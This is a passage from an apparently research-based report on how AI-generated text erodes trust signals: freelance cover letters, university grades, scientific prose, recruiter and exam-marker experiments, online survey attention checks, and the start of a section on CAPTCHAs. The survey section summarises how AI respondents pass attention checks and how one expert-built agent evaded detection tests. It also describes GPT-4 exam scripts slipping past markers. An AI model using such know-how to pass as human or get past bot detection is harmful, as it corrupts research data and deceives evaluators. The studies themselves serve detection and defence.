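Some of the remaining premium may be reasonable, because five-star ratings don't capture everything an employer wants and exist only for workers who got the job. But if the right weight was close to zero, employers were still giving cover letters too much weight when the data ended, 15 months after the button's launch. The premium for each point had by then fallen to about a third of its old level, a larger drop than the table shows, because scores had become more spread out. A third of the old weight for 15 months is equivalent to about five months of full trust.

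### A simulated market without letters

The records show whom employers hired but not how able those workers were. To estimate what the market loses when cover letters stop working as a signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT.

Each worker in the model has an ability, a, and a cost, c, which is the lowest payment they would accept. The worker chooses a bid, b, and an amount of effort to put into the letter, e, to make this as large as possible:

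P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a))

P is the chance of winning the job, so the first part is the expected profit. The second part is the trouble of writing the letter, which is smaller for abler workers. Employers see the bid, the letter and facts such as the worker's reputation and country. They can't see effort or ability, but they know abler workers tend to send better letters.

The records show how the chance of winning varied with bids and with time spent on letters. From this, Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's cost and ability by finding the values that would make that worker's choices the best ones. For example, if someone spent three minutes on a letter even though the extra time could earn them very little, writing must have come easily to them, which the model treats as high ability.

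By these estimates, cover letters were a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Reputation, country and time of arrival together explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs.

They then simulated the same market without letters. Workers chose new bids, and employers chose among workers by price and by what they knew about each type of worker. Employers hired workers in the bottom fifth of ability 14 percent more often and those in the top fifth 19 percent less often. Very able, expensive workers lost the most, with 24 percent fewer hires, because they could no longer show why they were worth the price. Expensive workers who were not very able got 39 percent more hires, though from a low base. The average winning bid fell by 5 percent.

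Nobody has observed these changes in the real market. The model estimates ability from how people apply, assumes that letters become completely uninformative, and leaves out the private messages in which employers can question applicants. The real market also doesn't clearly match the simulated one. Employers in the simulation rely more on price when they have no letters to go on, but in reality the lowest bidder won 24 percent of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and only 16 percent afterwards. This comparison isn't a clean test, because the number of applications per job had doubled, which makes it harder for any one bidder to win.

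The steady totals that Cui and colleagues report are consistent with the simulation, which predicts only a small drop in hiring. Employers can fill the same number of jobs at similar prices and still choose worse workers.

### What newcomers lose

Reputation seems to have been a sound replacement for cover letters. In Galdin and Silbert's data, it predicted five-star work about as well in 2024 as it had before ChatGPT, within the margin of error. Years of reviews from paying customers are harder to fake with AI than a letter is.

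Newcomers have no such reviews. Even before ChatGPT, employers valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than an otherwise similar worker who had never won a job on the site. A good letter could help a newcomer make up part of that difference, but by 2024 employers valued letters less and reputation more.

When the simulation removes all cover letters, employers hire newcomers 6.7 percent less often, workers with low reputations 7.5 percent less often, and workers with high reputations 2.2 percent more often. These changes are much smaller than the changes by ability, because most of the harm within each group falls on able people, including those with established reputations.

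Neither team measured how newcomers' chances of being hired changed. The growing value of reputation suggests that they got worse, but that growth may have another cause. The site lists bids mainly by reputation, and with twice as many applications per job, employers are less likely to read down to a newcomer's. The damage could also last, since a worker needs a first job to earn a first review.

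In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that an employer could hire someone for the first 10 percent of a job before deciding whether to commit to the rest. A trial like this would let a newcomer demonstrate ability without a track record. It would also take up the employer's time, which may be hard to justify for a job worth $100. For more valuable jobs, Galdin expects employers to need live conversations and perhaps live tests.

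### Why other employers may be slower

Employers on Freelancer.com had good reasons to react quickly. Many were spending their own money. The small coding jobs usually took hours or days, so a bad choice soon became obvious. Every bid came with a work history, so an employer who distrusted the letter could rely on that instead. But most employers hired too rarely to learn much from their own mistakes.

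A recruiter at an ordinary company spends the company's money and may not learn for months whether a new employee is any good. Many applicants, especially recent graduates, have no reviews or comparable record, and Cui and colleagues warn that letters may be harder to replace in such markets. They also note that Freelancer.com caps each worker's monthly bids, which may have prevented the flood of applications that other employers could face. These differences suggest that a month is near the fast end of the range.

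But slow feedback may matter less than it seems. If employers on Freelancer.com became suspicious from the news and the look of the letters, recruiters could do the same without waiting to see how their hires turn out. Recruiters also read far more letters than someone who hires one programmer a year, and experienced employers on the site reacted most. Experiments such as *Labor market signals* (2026) test how recruiters judge letters when they know about AI, but can't show how soon recruiters would have become suspicious unprompted.

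Recruiters may therefore notice the problem quickly but take a long time to find a better signal than the letter. Employers on Freelancer.com were still rewarding good letters more than a year later, even though the alternative was on the same screen.

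## Grade and publication records: signals that kept being issued

Employers on Freelancer.com could discount a cover letter as soon as they doubted it. University grades are harder to correct, because instructors usually don't learn how their graduates do at work, and employers usually don't know how students earned their grades. After ChatGPT came out, universities kept grading homework that a chatbot could do. At one large university in Texas, the share of A's then rose faster in courses with more writing and coding.

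### More A's in Texas

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at an unnamed selective public university in Texas, given in the fall semesters of 2018 to 2025. Texas law requires public universities to post their undergraduate syllabuses online, so Chirikov could see what work each course had set before ChatGPT existed.

A language model listed the tasks in each course's fall 2022 syllabus, such as "write essay" or "present findings". It counted a two-page essay and a five-page essay as the same task. A course's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that involve writing or coding. A course with eight tasks, of which only an essay and a computer program count, scores 0.25, close to the average of 0.24.

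Chirikov then fitted this equation:

share of A's = course effect + year effect + β × after × exposure + error

"After" is 1 from fall 2023 onwards and 0 before. The course effect accounts for lasting differences in leniency between courses, and the year effect accounts for anything that moved grades in every course at once. β then measures how much more the share of A's rose in exposed courses. As in Cui and colleagues' difference-in-differences study of the letter-writing button, this works only if the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly did from 2018 to 2022.

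The estimate of β was 13 percentage points, about 30 percent of the average share of A's in 2022 (44 percent). It compares a course that sets only writing or coding with one that sets none. Hardly any courses set only writing or coding, and three-quarters had an exposure score of 0.36 or less. For a course of average exposure, the estimate implies about 3 extra points. Courses with any writing or coding gained 4 points more than courses with none. The average share of A's across all courses rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

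Some press reports make the change sound larger. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, gave the 30 percent figure as the increase in AI-exposed classes generally. In Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, Chirikov says "We have a C student who is now an A student". The paper's estimates suggest that the new A's came mostly from students who would otherwise have got an A-minus or a B-plus, though some C students may also have moved up to an A. The share of students with C's barely changed.

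The 0.12-point rise in grade point average (GPA), on a scale where an A is worth 4, comes from all 319 courses and, like the 13 points, compares full exposure with none. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) wrongly ties the rise to courses with a lot of homework, while The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* correctly does not. Chirikov estimated a further rise of 0.13 where homework counted for more, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

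### Did students learn more?

If AI had made students better writers, they should also have done better in supervised exams, where they can't use a chatbot. Chirikov therefore split the courses by whether take-home work made up more than 30 percent of the final grade, the median share. The table shows the estimates, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

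| Comparison | Change in share of A's (points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding, all courses | +13 | 7 to 19 |
| Writing and coding, courses with less homework | +2 | −7 to 11 |
| Additional rise in courses with more homework | +16 | 4 to 29 |
| Coding only | +3 | −22 to 28 |
| Oral presentations | +6 | −12 to 24 |

The homework comparison is the best evidence that chatbots were doing students' work for them, but it isn't conclusive. The range for courses with less homework is consistent with a modest gain in learning, and Chirikov had only final grades. Separate homework and exam marks for the same students, like the practice and exam scores in the Turkish mathematics trial, would be more convincing.

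The oral presentations were meant as a check, since AI helps less with speaking in front of a class. Chirikov found no significant rise for them, but this adds little because the estimate's range is wide enough to include the 13-point rise found for writing and coding. The coding result is even less precise because only 7 percent of the courses set any coding work, so the main finding is really about writing.

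The study can't show whether anyone cheated, because the grades are totals for each course and the data don't record who used AI. The university had no general rule against using AI, and by 2025 about 63 percent of the courses had their own policies. A student who used a chatbot with permission could still have received an A for skill they didn't have.

A single university can't represent all universities, either. Chirikov cites a 2025 study by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, which found that grades at an Israeli university also rose and bunched together in courses assessed at home. Median GPAs have been rising at many North Carolina universities, but Hartman (2026) reports in *A Is for Average* that the cause isn't clear.

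Chirikov shows that A's became more common in exposed courses, but not that an A now predicts a student's later performance less well. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and researchers could address it by checking whether grades in essay-based introductory courses still predict results in later courses with supervised exams.

### What universities changed

At Princeton, instructors reacted before the university did. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) reports that instructors have replaced a significant proportion of take-home exams with in-class exams since the pandemic, and especially since late 2022. But nobody supervised the in-class exams either. Under an honor code dating from 1893, students pledged not to cheat and to report anyone who did.

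The replacement signal could be forged too. Classmates could not easily spot a student using a chatbot on a small device, and students were reluctant to report one another openly for fear of being shamed on social media. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 the faculty voted almost unanimously to have staff supervise all in-class exams. The rule took effect on 1 July, 43 months after ChatGPT's release. That figure overstates how long Princeton trusted take-home exams, since many instructors had already dropped them. It may also overstate the lag for in-class exams, because smuggling a chatbot into an exam room probably did not become easy until some time after that release.

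At about the same time, Stanford announced in *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring*, after several years of study, that instructors across the university could supervise in-person assessments from 1 September 2026.

Harvard's faculty also voted in May 2026, by 458 to 201, to limit A's to 20 percent of the students in a course plus four. Starting in fall 2027, the cap will allow 6 A's in a class of 10 and 34 in a class of 150. It does not appear to be a reaction to AI, since Harvard's review of grading began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and the university's own account of the vote, Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, does not mention AI. The share of A's rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*.

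A cap on A's also doesn't stop forging. If a chatbot wrote the best essays in a course, the students who used it would get the remaining A's. Scarcer A's may increase forging, because in Frankel and Kartik's model people try harder to game a score when more depends on it. Supervision deals with forging directly, but only for the part of the grade that comes from exams.

### What a higher cut-off means

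Few job postings on Handshake, a site for entry-level jobs, ask for a GPA. Of those that do, nearly a quarter required at least 3.5 in 2026, compared with 9 percent in 2020, according to the article in To Vima. Employers could be asking for higher grades because they trust grades less, but they could just as easily be relying on grades more.

Some of the increase may have come from employers with low cut-offs no longer asking for a GPA. NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, found that 73 percent of employers screened applicants by GPA in 2019 and 42 percent in 2026, typically with a minimum of 3.0. If the postings asking for a GPA on Handshake fell by the same proportion, and all the employers who stopped asking had cut-offs below 3.5, the share requiring 3.5 would have risen from 9 to about 16 percent even if no employer raised its cut-off.

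The remaining increase fits employers relying on grades better than it fits employers distrusting them. An employer who thought grades had become meaningless would gain only a shorter pile of applications by asking for higher ones. That may be part of the aim, since the article describes companies swamped with applicants for entry-level jobs. But most companies that use a cut-off also tell the research firm Veris Insights that it is at least somewhat helpful. Angelo (2026), in *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring*, also describes recruiters returning to degrees and grades. NACE's surveys show only a small recovery in GPA screening, from 37 percent of employers in 2023 to 42 percent in the latest survey. Whitford (2025), in *Jobs Report*, notes that the latest survey polled just 183 employers, so the recovery could be chance.

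Raising a GPA cut-off makes sense if everyone's grades have risen together. At Harvard, the median GPA at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years. An employer who once used a cut-off of 3.56 to select the top half of the class would now need a cut-off of 3.83.

Forging does a different kind of damage because it changes who has high grades. Suppose that 26 of an employer's 100 applicants have a GPA above 3.5, and 20 of those 26 can do the job. Chatbots then raise many people's grades, so that 48 applicants have a GPA above 3.5, of whom 24 can do the job. The employer raises the cut-off until only 26 are left. If grades above 3.5 are no longer related to ability, about 13 of those 26 will be able to do the job, down from 20.

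An employer who suspected forging would do better to give less weight to grades from essay courses and more to grades from supervised exams. A single GPA cut-off doesn't distinguish between the two. A cut-off of 3.5 is also especially sensitive to the grade changes in Texas, where AI seems mainly to have turned A-minuses and B-pluses into A's.

Some evidence suggests that people give A's too much credit even when they understand how the grading works. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, asked 926 members of the American public to act as hiring managers and set wages for people who had taken a maths test. Some managers saw only grades from B-minus to B-plus, and others only grades from A-minus to A-plus. Both scales divided the test scores the same way, and the managers' answers showed that they knew this. They still estimated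 higher scores for people with A's, offered them higher wages and put more weight on the grade. Professional recruiters might do better, but the result suggests that people don't fully discount grade inflation even when they know about it.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Good writing has also served as a rough sign of good science, on the theory that people who describe their work precisely probably did it carefully. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether this still holds. The study examined more than 260,000 manuscripts written since 2023, mostly preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

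To find papers written with AI, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for the same differences in newer abstracts. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Complexity is only a stand-in for polish, since bad prose can have long sentences too, but measures of promotional language and of certain grammatical constructions gave similar results.

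Papers written without AI were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if their prose was more complex, but AI-assisted papers with more complex prose were less likely to have done so. This was true in all three preprint collections, which together cover most of the sciences and social sciences. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. AI-assisted papers also had more complex prose on average, so a reader who took complexity as a sign of quality would have been drawn to the papers in which it was associated with worse outcomes.

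This study, though, measures a paper's quality by its reviewers' verdict, which the prose can influence. If reviewers had still rewarded complex writing for its own sake, it should have helped AI-assisted papers too, unless the research in those papers was much weaker. Reviewers may have judged the research rather than the writing, or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked it down. Either way, they seem to have stopped rewarding such prose within about a year of ChatGPT's release, since ICLR's reviewers were working in late 2023. An independent measure of quality, such as whether other scientists could reproduce the results, would show whether they were right to do so.

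The study also can't establish cause and effect. The detector misses chatbot text that people have edited heavily, and the most complex AI-assisted papers may be those whose authors left the most to the chatbot. The data end in June 2024, before much better models arrived.

Hiring committees and funders also use the number of papers a scientist produces as a signal. After researchers began using AI, they posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints than similar researchers who didn't use it, depending on the collection. The gain reached 89 percent among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had presumably found writing in English a burden. For them, a longer list of papers may reflect research they could always do but struggled to write up, while for others it may reflect thinner work, and a committee that only counts papers can't tell the difference.

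Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely on an author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt the people AI had just helped, much as newcomers to Freelancer.com probably suffered as reputation came to matter more there.

### Why an issuer may see no loss

A university whose grades are becoming less reliable may see most of its own statistics improve, which gives administrators no reason to worry. In the Texas courses, the average GPA rose from 3.40 in 2022 to 3.49 in 2025, while the share of D's and F's fell from 3.3 to 2.4 percent. Chirikov detected no change in enrollment in the exposed courses.

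Pu and colleagues cite research showing that inflated grades raise people's earnings at first, but that the gain fades as employers learn what their hires can do. One of the studies, *Grades and Employer Learning* (2021), measured this using a nationwide change in Denmark's grading scale. An employer that discovers a graduate can't write will probably give that person smaller raises, but it has little reason to tell the university and may not know which course awarded the A.

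In the meantime, generous grades help a university's graduates get their first jobs, particularly if employers are as impressed by A's as the managers in Pu and colleagues' experiment. Any harm comes later. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) found that when schoolteachers give higher grades than their students' work deserves, those students go on to score lower on tests, attend college less and earn less. For each year that a teacher one standard deviation more generous than average teaches, students lose a total of about $214,000 in lifetime earnings, and the teacher bears none of that loss.

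Even instructors who see the problem have little reason to act alone. Strict graders risk worse student evaluations, which can count against them when they seek promotion. Stuart Shieber, who chaired Harvard's grading committee, described grade inflation as a problem that "everyone saw" but no one could fix alone. Yale was still issuing grades in April 2026, when a Yale report stated that grades exist to communicate what students have learned and that at Yale "they no longer do".

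Better assessment also takes more of the issuer's time, and supervised exams can't replace all homework. Chirikov points out that an exam of a few hours can't test the sustained work of writing a research paper or building an app. Some instructors have made partial changes anyway. Chelsea Schein, who teaches at the Wharton School and works for Veris Insights, gave homework less weight after realising that AI could get full marks on it.

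Princeton acted when cheating began to hurt people inside the university. Kim Lane Scheppele, a professor there, said in an email quoted by AACRAO, an association of university registrars, that much of the demand for supervision came from students who thought there was too much cheating. Honest students compete with cheaters for grades and can complain to the dean. But students don't always want stricter assessment. At Harvard, where many students would lose their A's under the cap, 85 percent of those who answered a student survey opposed it.

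## Controlled experiments with recruiters, investors, exam markers and surveys

Records of real decisions rarely show what the decision-makers knew about AI, but researchers can control this in an experiment. They can tell some evaluators exactly which work involved AI, warn others that some of it did, and tell the rest nothing. In such experiments, evaluators changed their judgments when they knew which pieces AI had helped with. A general warning made little difference on average, and those told nothing generally gave AI-assisted work higher marks.

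### Evaluators who know which work used AI

Cowgill and colleagues tested their model of pitches in spring and summer 2023. They recruited 343 writers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About half the writers applied for two jobs, one in data science and one in management consulting. The others pitched two start-ups, one in retail and one in education. Each writer had experience in only one of their two fields, so the researchers knew which pitches came from experts. Everyone wrote each pitch unaided and could then improve it with ChatGPT.

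Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing in those fields, judged eight pitches each. They rated each pitch's quality from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that its writer had experience in the field. They also said how much they would pay for a costlier signal, such as a background check on the applicant or market research on the start-up. Every evaluator knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, so the study does not show how evaluators would have judged the pitches without knowing.

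These evaluators seem to have discounted ChatGPT's help almost completely. They rated experts' pitches 0.16 points higher on quality than non-experts' pitches, and judged experts about 4 percentage points more likely to have the experience. ChatGPT raised quality ratings by about 0.1 points. If evaluators had treated that improvement like any other, their estimates of the likelihood of expertise should have risen by 2 or 3 percentage points. The estimates averaged 45 percent with and without ChatGPT, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 1 percentage point.

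Discounting stopped evaluators from overrating the writers as a group, but it couldn't restore the information that the pitches had lost. The reported 4 to 9 percent rise in screening errors combines two measures. The evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4 percent. The squared gap between their estimates and the truth rose by 8 or 9 percent when measured in logarithms, which give small errors more influence. The plain average of that squared gap rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, a difference that chance could explain.

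Most of the change was in confidence. Evaluators chose from five bands of probability. They picked the most extreme band on the correct side 22 percent of the time without ChatGPT and 19 percent of the time with it. For the most extreme band on the wrong side, the rate fell from 17 percent to 16.

The pitches were a poor guide to expertise even without AI. An evaluator who answered "50 percent" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25, lower than that of the real evaluators in either condition. AI may have done little damage here partly because the pitches carried little information to begin with.

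When a pitch had involved ChatGPT, evaluators said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more, or about $2 on top of $37, for the signal that was harder to produce. These were only stated amounts, but they suggest that evaluators knew the pitches had become less useful. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often wanted an interview instead.

ChatGPT's effect depended on who was writing, so discounting every AI-assisted pitch equally would have been a mistake. It raised the squared error by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries but lowered it by about a sixth for writers from other countries, apparently because experts in the second group gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts already knew their industry's English terms and could use the tool better in that field. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the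 main result, since the evaluators' own uncertainty did not clearly differ between the two groups of writers.

### A warning compared with a label

*Labor market signals* compares how recruiters respond to a general warning about AI and to a label on each cover letter. Four economists at Tilburg University in the Netherlands hired 401 recruiters through Prolific and gave each five cover letters to grade. The letters came from a pool of twelve, half of them written by students who had access to ChatGPT. One group of recruiters got no information about AI, a second learned that some of the letters had involved ChatGPT, and a third learned which ones.

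The table shows the odds that a recruiter rated an applicant as likely to get an interview, calculated from the study's estimates. In each row, the odds for recruiters with no information are set at 1. The "best third" are the letters that recruiters in an earlier experiment graded highest.

| Cover letters | No information | General warning | Label on each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without ChatGPT | 1 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
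| All, with ChatGPT | 1 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Best third, without ChatGPT | 1 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Best third, with ChatGPT | 1 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

Recruiters treated the letters written with ChatGPT much the same whatever they were told. The labels helped applicants who had written without it. Their letters did better with the label than with the warning, and that difference is unlikely to be chance, especially in the best third. The difference between the label and no information is less certain.

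The warning had no clear effect across all the letters. It may have hurt the best unaided ones, where the odds fell to 0.57, but the evidence is borderline and comes from only two letters. If the drop is real, recruiters who suspected AI but couldn't tell which letters used it penalized good writers who hadn't. A label would then help mainly by showing that these writers hadn't used AI.

The warning probably did so little for two reasons. Recruiters already believed that 61 percent of applicants used such tools, so they learned almost nothing new from it. They also couldn't tell which letters it applied to. When asked to pick out the letters written with ChatGPT, the warned recruiters were right 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Recruiters who were more confident in their judgment were no more accurate.

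Even a very specific warning may not help people who can't tell the difference. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants talked to two partners at the same time, knowing that one was a human and the other a machine, and had to decide which was which. They did no better than chance when the machine was one of three AI systems given suitable instructions.

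The Tilburg economists also built a model of the labor market, in which AI lowers total output by up to 0.8 percent because firms expect inflated letters, discount all applications and match people to jobs less well. Warning recruiters did not lead them to discount applications on average, though given what they already believed, they may have been discounting letters before the experiment.

In the experiment, 49 percent of recruiters favored requiring applicants to disclose AI use. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the four economists, suggests that European disclosure rules now under discussion could make hiring resemble the labeled condition (*AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a 2026 summary posted by SUFE, a university in Shanghai). But the labels in the experiment were true. Since recruiters rewarded letters written without ChatGPT, applicants would gain by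 claiming not to have used it, and they could lie about it with no effort.

### Evaluators whom nobody told

The twelve letters came from the Tilburg team's first experiment, in spring 2024. The team gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT 3.5, which was the best free version at the time, and the others were blocked from using it. Two recruiters from each company graded the letters addressed to their firm. They didn't know that AI was involved, because their managers had described the exercise as a check on whether the firm's recruiters graded consistently.

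These recruiters graded the ChatGPT group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher. The gain was largest among weak letters and came mostly from better introductions and closings. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview those applicants.

They didn't necessarily see through the letters. Their interest in an applicant depended mainly on the letter's clarity and its section about motivation, and ChatGPT didn't clearly improve either. It cut language errors by more than a third, but its longer words made the text harder to read. Students asked it for help explaining their motivation, without much success.

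The finding on interviews is also imprecise. Recruiters gave 28 percent of the letters written without ChatGPT a high chance of leading to an interview. The data for the ChatGPT group are compatible with a share anywhere from about 14 to 48 percent, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. ChatGPT 3.5 was long out of date by the time the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted *Labor market signals* in February 2026, and Zaccaria expects stronger tools to have larger effects.

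In the later experiment, recruiters with no information graded the best ChatGPT letters well below the best unaided ones. This is one hint that recruiters discount AI-written letters without being told to. But there were only two letters of each kind, so the difference may be due to those particular letters rather than to AI.

The Tilburg team also had ChatGPT grade the letters, and it consistently gave higher scores to the ones it had helped to write, even though they weren't labelled. An employer that screens applications with a chatbot could therefore give more weight to polish that came from AI than a human recruiter would.

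University exam markers had more reason for suspicion than the Dutch recruiters, but *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) found that they missed nearly all the AI-written work. In summer 2023, the researchers created fake students at the University of Reading in England and submitted 63 exam scripts, written entirely by GPT-4, for five psychology courses. Real students took the same exams at home and submitted 1,134 scripts. Some exams asked for short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers removed reference lists from GPT-4's answers and added minimal formatting, but made no other changes.

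Markers raised concerns about 4 of the 63 AI scripts and mentioned AI in only 2 of them, so 94 percent went undetected. The 6 percent they flagged may overstate their ability to spot AI, since markers sometimes flag honest work too. The AI scripts scored about 5 percentage points higher than students' scripts, or half the gap between one British degree class and the next. The AI scripts in a course would have a higher median mark than an equal number of randomly chosen student scripts from that course 83 percent of the time.

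AI did worse in only one course, a final-year course for which the researchers submitted just three scripts. The result may reflect a weakness of GPT-4 in more abstract reasoning, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

Nobody told the markers about the test, but they knew that students might use AI to answer exam questions. ChatGPT was in the news every day. The department had discussed what it meant for exams, and its misconduct guidance listed warning signs such as answers that seemed too good to be true. Some markers had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. The markers were therefore in much the same position as the Tilburg recruiters who got a general warning.

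Markers also have less freedom than recruiters, who can pay less attention to a letter they distrust. A marker who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI wrote an excellent answer must either give it the mark it earns under the marking scheme or report the student for misconduct. Markers' private doubts may therefore never affect grades, which could help explain why grades rise even at universities whose staff know what chatbots can do.

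### Surveys after a public demonstration

People who run online surveys can't see who is answering. For years they have relied on *attention checks*, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, and excluded respondents who fail them. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that researchers designed these checks to catch careless people, not software built to imitate an attentive respondent.

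*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an AI respondent on 20 attention checks, 300 times each. The AI made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent, and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time. The paper's publication in the journal PNAS in November 2025 was in effect a warning to everyone who runs online surveys.

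Westwood measured how easily AI can pass a survey's checks, not how often people use it to do so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reply to Westwood*. They also object that Westwood tested single surveys, whereas platforms such as Prolific also track each participant's identity, devices and behavior over time, so an AI respondent would need to build up a believable history without getting caught. Rothschild and colleagues are not neutral, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected their reply.

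Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on AI systems and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests flagged many AI systems and almost no people, but the attention check was not one of them. The most effective test checked typing patterns, such as whether the rhythm was unusually fast or even.

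Only 2.4 percent of the people who took the survey in person failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A failure does not prove that someone used AI, because people working at home may paste in text or look up answers. When participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding respondents who had failed a test lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

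A Prolific-funded study also found large differences between suppliers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

People may still be using chatbots to help with individual answers, which Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) found in a pilot study on Prolific that 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

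Surveys that anyone with a link can answer are more exposed than the platforms. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. The researchers had expected about 60, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses. The large number revealed the problem, but a more patient forger could have submitted fewer.

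Some researchers published work that relied on attention checks against AI after Westwood's demonstration. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, published in July 2026, asked 509 online participants to type one highlighted word, partly to screen out AI-generated responses. The researchers excluded 69 participants (14 percent) who got it wrong or left it blank. They may have collected the data before Westwood's paper appeared, so the publication date alone doesn't show that they ignored it.

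If AI passes that check as easily as it passed Westwood's, the check slightly increases the share of respondents who are AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are AI and 14 percent of the 900 people fail. The check removes 126 people and no AI, which raises the AI share from 10 to 11.4 percent. The check may still be worth keeping to remove careless people, but passing it is no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

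The newer tests are much harder to beat, at least for now. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build AI respondents that could get past them. The tests caught all six respondents that experts built without knowing what the survey contained. One expert who knew the tests and could practice on them built a respondent that went undetected, though it did not attempt one of the five tests. This respondent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and took nearly three times as long as a person. Running it for the fee would lose money, but someone who wanted to change a survey's result might still pay for it.

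### What short experiments miss

In an experiment, the researchers decide what each evaluator knows, so evaluators don't have to wait for news of a forgery. The Tilburg labels show how recruiters respond to reliable information about each letter, but not how many years a company might take to get that information, if it ever did.

The evaluators also had little chance to learn. The Tilburg recruiters on Prolific read five letters each, and Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators read eight pitches each. Neither group worked with the people they chose. After so few applications, they were unlikely to notice the kind of repeated wording that may have made employers suspicious in the Freelancer.com market Galdin and Silbert studied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how quickly people become suspicious on their own.

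These experiments may also overestimate how quickly institutions act. A participant can change a rating immediately, but a university that wants to replace take-home exams has to find rooms and supervisors and get the change approved. Universities also have incentives to keep online exams, whether or not markers can spot AI. Scarfe and colleagues note that these exams save universities money and please students.

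What the control group already knows about AI also changes from year to year. Recruiters who had never heard of ChatGPT were easy to find in December 2022, but by the time of the Tilburg experiment, recruiters assumed that most applicants used such tools. Comparing warned with unwarned recruiters now measures only what a warning adds to what they already know. That effect could be zero even if recruiters have changed their habits a great deal since 2022.

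Researchers could measure trust lag by repeating the same experiment every year. Each time, they would give the same cover letters to a new group of recruiters, without telling them anything about AI, and record how much better the polished letters did than the plain ones. If that advantage shrank, the yearly results would show how fast recruiters were withdrawing their trust. Researchers would also need letters that differ in something AI can't easily supply, such as relevant work experience, to check that recruiters hadn't just become less interested in cover letters.

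## Attack tests: what solving CAPTCHAs shows about their continued use

Websites have been trying to keep machines out for much longer than survey researchers have. Many use a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". This is usually a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, so that a correct answer signals that the visitor is human. Software can now solve the most common picture puzzles about as often as people can, yet many websites still use them. Some of these sites may never have treated a correct answer as strong evidence that a visitor is human, so their continued use of CAPTCHAs may not be a trust lag.

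### Solving rates since 2016

The earliest CAPTCHAs made people type distorted letters. By 2014, automated tools could read these with over 99 percent accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Many sites moved on to picture tests, most often through Google's reCAPTCHA, where people select the squares that contain an object such as a bus or a fire hydrant.

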